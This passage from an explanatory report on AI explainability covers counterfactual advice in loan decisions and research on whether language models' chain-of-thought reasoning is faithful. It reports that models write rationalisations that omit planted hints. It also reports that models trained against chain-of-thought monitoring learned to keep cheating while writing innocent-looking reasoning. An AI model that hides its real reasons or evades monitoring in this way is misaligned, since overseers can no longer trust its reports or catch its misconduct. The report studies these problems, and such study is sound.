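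Other recent methods try to cover more of the networks a bank might end up with. *ElliCE* (2026) searches for advice that works for every model that fits the data almost equally well, using a formula for the worst prediction among those models. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) requires predictions for the changed input to be confident and to vary little, and gives probabilistic guarantees. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that guarantee, with a certain probability, that a set of recommended actions will remain valid after the population and the model change. A bank could avoid much of the problem by promising to honour its advice for a year.

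An explanation remains true of the original network even if its advice fails after retraining. An income of 7 would still have changed the applicant's result from refusal to approval, even if the retrained network has a higher threshold. Making the advice safer can make the explanation worse. If the bank tells her to aim for 7.5, she is more likely to get a loan next year, but she may think that 7 would have been too low this time. The bank can avoid this by giving her both numbers and saying which one includes a margin.

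### One changed case and the general rule

The network's full function entails every counterfactual in this section, but a single counterfactual isn't a deductive-nomological explanation, because it states no law and doesn't entail the actual output. For example, "The bank would approve an income of 7 with a debt of 4" doesn't entail that the bank refuses an income of 5, because a bank that approved everyone would also approve an income of 7. A single counterfactual also doesn't meet Woodward's definition, which requires a generalisation that covers both the actual and the counterfactual case. Wachter and colleagues include the actual output in their full wording, but they report it instead of deriving it.

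The claim that an answer is the nearest one supplies much of what is missing. If 7 is the lowest income that the bank approves with a debt of 4, the bank refuses everyone with that debt and a lower income, including our applicant. If (5.2, 3.4) is the approved input nearest to hers in a straight line, the bank refuses everyone whose input is less than 0.63 from hers. Both statements are general and entail her refusal.

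They are also much harder to verify. The bank can confirm that an income of 7 is enough by running the network once, but this doesn't show that 6.9 is too low. A search that follows gradients may also miss a nearer counterfactual. To prove that none exists, the bank would need the kind of solver that computes sufficient reasons, and these solvers still can't handle the largest networks.

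## Can a language model's stated reason explain its answer?

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary words. These reasons are much easier to understand than a saliency map, but they may not be why the model gave that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues used their attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. They found that Haiku combined calculation with something like a memorised table, including an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked Haiku how it got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the 1. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where a model's account omits part of what it did.

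Carrying the 1 proves that 36 + 59 = 95. The premises are true, the rules of arithmetic are general, and the conclusion follows. The proof justifies Haiku's answer, but it doesn't explain why Haiku wrote "95", because it would be just as sound if Haiku had written "94".

### Banking laws for a computer's decisions

Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025), in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, built a credit-scoring system that explains its predictions in Hempel's form. The predictions come from a random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, not from a neural network. They trained the forest on 700 applicants from a German dataset and tested it on another 300. They also wrote 15 "laws" by hand, for example that stable employment and high savings mean an applicant is not high-risk.

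For each prediction, the software finds laws that fit the applicant and puts them into a sentence. One explanation begins, "The model predicts a 'Good credit' because based on banking laws", then cites a loan longer than 12 months, among other things.

The word "because" makes this a claim about the model. But in the experiment, the forest learned from the data and made its predictions before the software compared them with the laws. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino report that 97% of the 300 predictions were correct and that the laws covered all of them, but neither figure shows that the forest used the laws.

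Some of the laws also conflict. One implies that young applicants with long loans are high-risk, but another implies that nobody with a loan of more than 12 months is high-risk. A 22-year-old who wants a five-year loan is therefore both high-risk and not high-risk, and the software could cite a law for either verdict. At least one of these laws must be false, and a deduction that uses a false law fails Hempel's truth requirement. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that the system can't yet handle conflicting rules, and they haven't yet tested its explanations on users.

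In one example, the system attributed an applicant's bad rating to the lack of a checking account. LIME, which scores how much each input contributed to the rating, gave the most negative score to the applicant's status as a foreign worker. LIME only approximates the random forest that produced the rating, so it may be wrong, but anyone with access to the forest could change that entry and run it again. If the rating improved, the applicant would have grounds to complain about a factor that the system's explanation left out.

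Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino also describe a design in which the model must consult the laws before it predicts. If the laws then determined the prediction, citing them would help explain it. Similarly, when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, we can ask whether that reasoning determines the answer.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of its input. Developers use this by getting models to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. These steps can affect the answer, whereas reasons the model gives afterwards cannot have caused it. Similarly, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a system that doesn't reason in writing can be made to produce a chain of thought, but the chain will play no role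 in how the system works.

The steps in a chain of thought may not influence the answer, even when they come before it. Šekrst and Geld note that people judge a chain of thought by whether the answer is right. A model can therefore do well even if its chain of thought doesn't accurately describe how it reached the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reason explains its answer by planting hints in the prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that the models often chose the option in that position, and that their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' stated reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the option in that position was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

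Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment in 2025 on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. The researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and the models usually chose the hinted answer, often when they would have answered differently without the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

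These rates depend on the hint. In a study by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. But *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this study tested only hints that invite a model to agree with the user. The rates also depend on which text people read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines hints that appear in a model's thinking but not in the answer it shows the user.

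### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation unless someone has checked it against the model. In their view, a chain is faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and it includes every critical factor, though not every internal operation. They would prefer the reasoning to be logically sound but don't require it, since a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its flaws.

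They think one reason models fail these tests is that a language model does many things in parallel, while a text can present only one line of reasoning at a time. The model may also have several ways to reach an answer. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, the model still answered 12.

People often rely on these texts anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the methods or safety arguments would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

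Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But when they replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases in one setting. So the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

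Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or when black squares marked the answer. The language model that checked for mentions missed more than two-thirds of them, so they repeated the three-dots test on cases where no words from the hint appeared, and reached the same conclusion.

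Their distinction is fair, but an incomplete explanation can still fail the person who asked for it. If someone asks why the model chose A rather than B, and it would have chosen B without the professor's opinion, then the explanation has left out the hint that answers her question. It doesn't help her that the model would have mentioned the hint in one of 15 other attempts.

Defenders of chain of thought have a better argument when the problem is hard. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, the text serves as its working memory and is therefore part of what causes the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that this may be true of some tasks, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. They cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who read models' reasoning and caught them cheating on tasks. When the researchers also used this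 monitoring to decide the models' rewards in training, the models learned to keep cheating while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

A model may need to write something before it answers without needing the particular words it writes. Some models solve more problems when they can produce meaningless dots before answering, presumably because this gives them more computation. Others do about as well after training on corrupted reasoning as after training on correct reasoning. To show that a chain of thought explains an answer, one must therefore show that the answer changes with the chain's content, as well as that the model does worse without the chain.

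### Swapping the reasoning

Suppose a bank asks a language model to decide on our applicant, and her file contains a note from a loan officer, "I would refuse this one." The model writes that a debt of 4 is too high for an income of 5, and refuses her. Without the note, it writes that her income covers her debt, and approves her. To find out whether the refusal came through the written reasoning or directly from the note, the bank can combine each version of the file with each version of the reasoning and let the model write only the decision:

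| File | Reasoning | Decision if only the reasoning matters | Decision if only the note matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| with note | "debt too high" | refuse | refuse |
| with note | "income covers debt" | approve | refuse |
| without note | "debt too high" | refuse | approve |
| without note | "income covers debt" | approve | approve |

The two mixed cases show whether the reasoning helped cause the decision. It did if the decision follows the reasoning, but if the decision follows the note, the reasoning was a rationalisation.

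Zaman and Srivastava used this test to measure both influences. Let x be the input without the hint and x′ the input with it, let c and c′ be the reasoning the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Then, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

In the bank's case, suppose the probability of refusal is 0.1 with neither the note nor the reasoning it led to, 0.2 with only the note, and 0.8 with only that reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.1 and the indirect effect 0.7, so most of the note's influence went through the reasoning.

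Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had an indirect effect in all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. This effect was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. When the answer was in the metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, so the reasoning was closer to a rationalisation.

A large indirect effect still doesn't make the reasoning a full explanation. The applicant would learn that the model treated her debt as too high, but not that it would have accepted the same debt without the officer's note. To find that out, the bank has to remove the note and rerun the model's reasoning from the beginning.

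The bank can test a single step in a similar way, by deleting or negating it. If the decision stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have reached the same decision another way. If the decision changes, the step may have had a real effect, or the model may have reacted to edited text unlike anything it would write. Barez and colleagues consider distinguishing these two causes an open problem.

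### Can anyone predict the next answer?

Stated reasons can also help people predict what a model will do with a changed input. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question about a described case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers used 7,000 such pairs and calculated

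gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test that included human users, and Mayne and colleagues call its findings positive.

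Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues call their measure a test of faithfulness, but in this report's terms it tests whether an explanation is grounded and informative. For example, the rule about minimum incomes would score perfectly on this measure for the loan network, even though it is not faithful to the network.

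In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for explanations of odd behaviour in ordinary use. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after another model, acting as investigator, renamed the parameters a and b. Further experiments supported the explanation that names suggesting a range mislead Gemma.

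This explanation is close to what both Hempel and Woodward wanted. It includes a generalisation that makes the mistake likely, as in Hempel's statistical explanations, and a correct description of what would have prevented it. It came from experiments on Gemma rather than from Gemma's own account. Karvonen and colleagues also gave a predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, including Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. None improved its predictions of what such edits would do.

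### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can try to train models to report more accurately why they answered as they did. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with hints and recorded how its answers changed when they removed the hints. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. A Llama model of similar size was exactly right 58.1% of the time after the same training.

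In another experiment, models were trained to predict what Qwen would write after part of its internal state was overwritten, for instance by inserting activity from a sentence about Rome while it processed one about Paris. The trained copy of Qwen predicted the output exactly in 64% of cases, and the trained Llama did so in 54%. This experiment is closer to a test of faithfulness because it concerns Qwen's internal steps.

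Li and colleagues conclude that models have access to their own workings that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues found weaker evidence for this. A model's own explanations beat those of other models that had given the same answer, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This dispute doesn't matter to the applicant, because a correct explanation is equally useful to her whichever model wrote it.

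Training models to give faithful reasons works best on narrow questions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to changed questions. This raised the monitoring score by 35 points for planted hints, but accuracy rose by only 2 points for more varied changes to the questions. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. The training rewards a model for admitting that it followed a hint, not for ignoring it, so a trained model may defer to hints as much as before.

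Karvonen and colleagues had more success with yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour. Training on these questions improved the models' predictions even for kinds of prompt not in the training data. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers point out that anyone who can run the model doesn't need its answers to these yes-or-no questions, because they can make the edit and see what happens.
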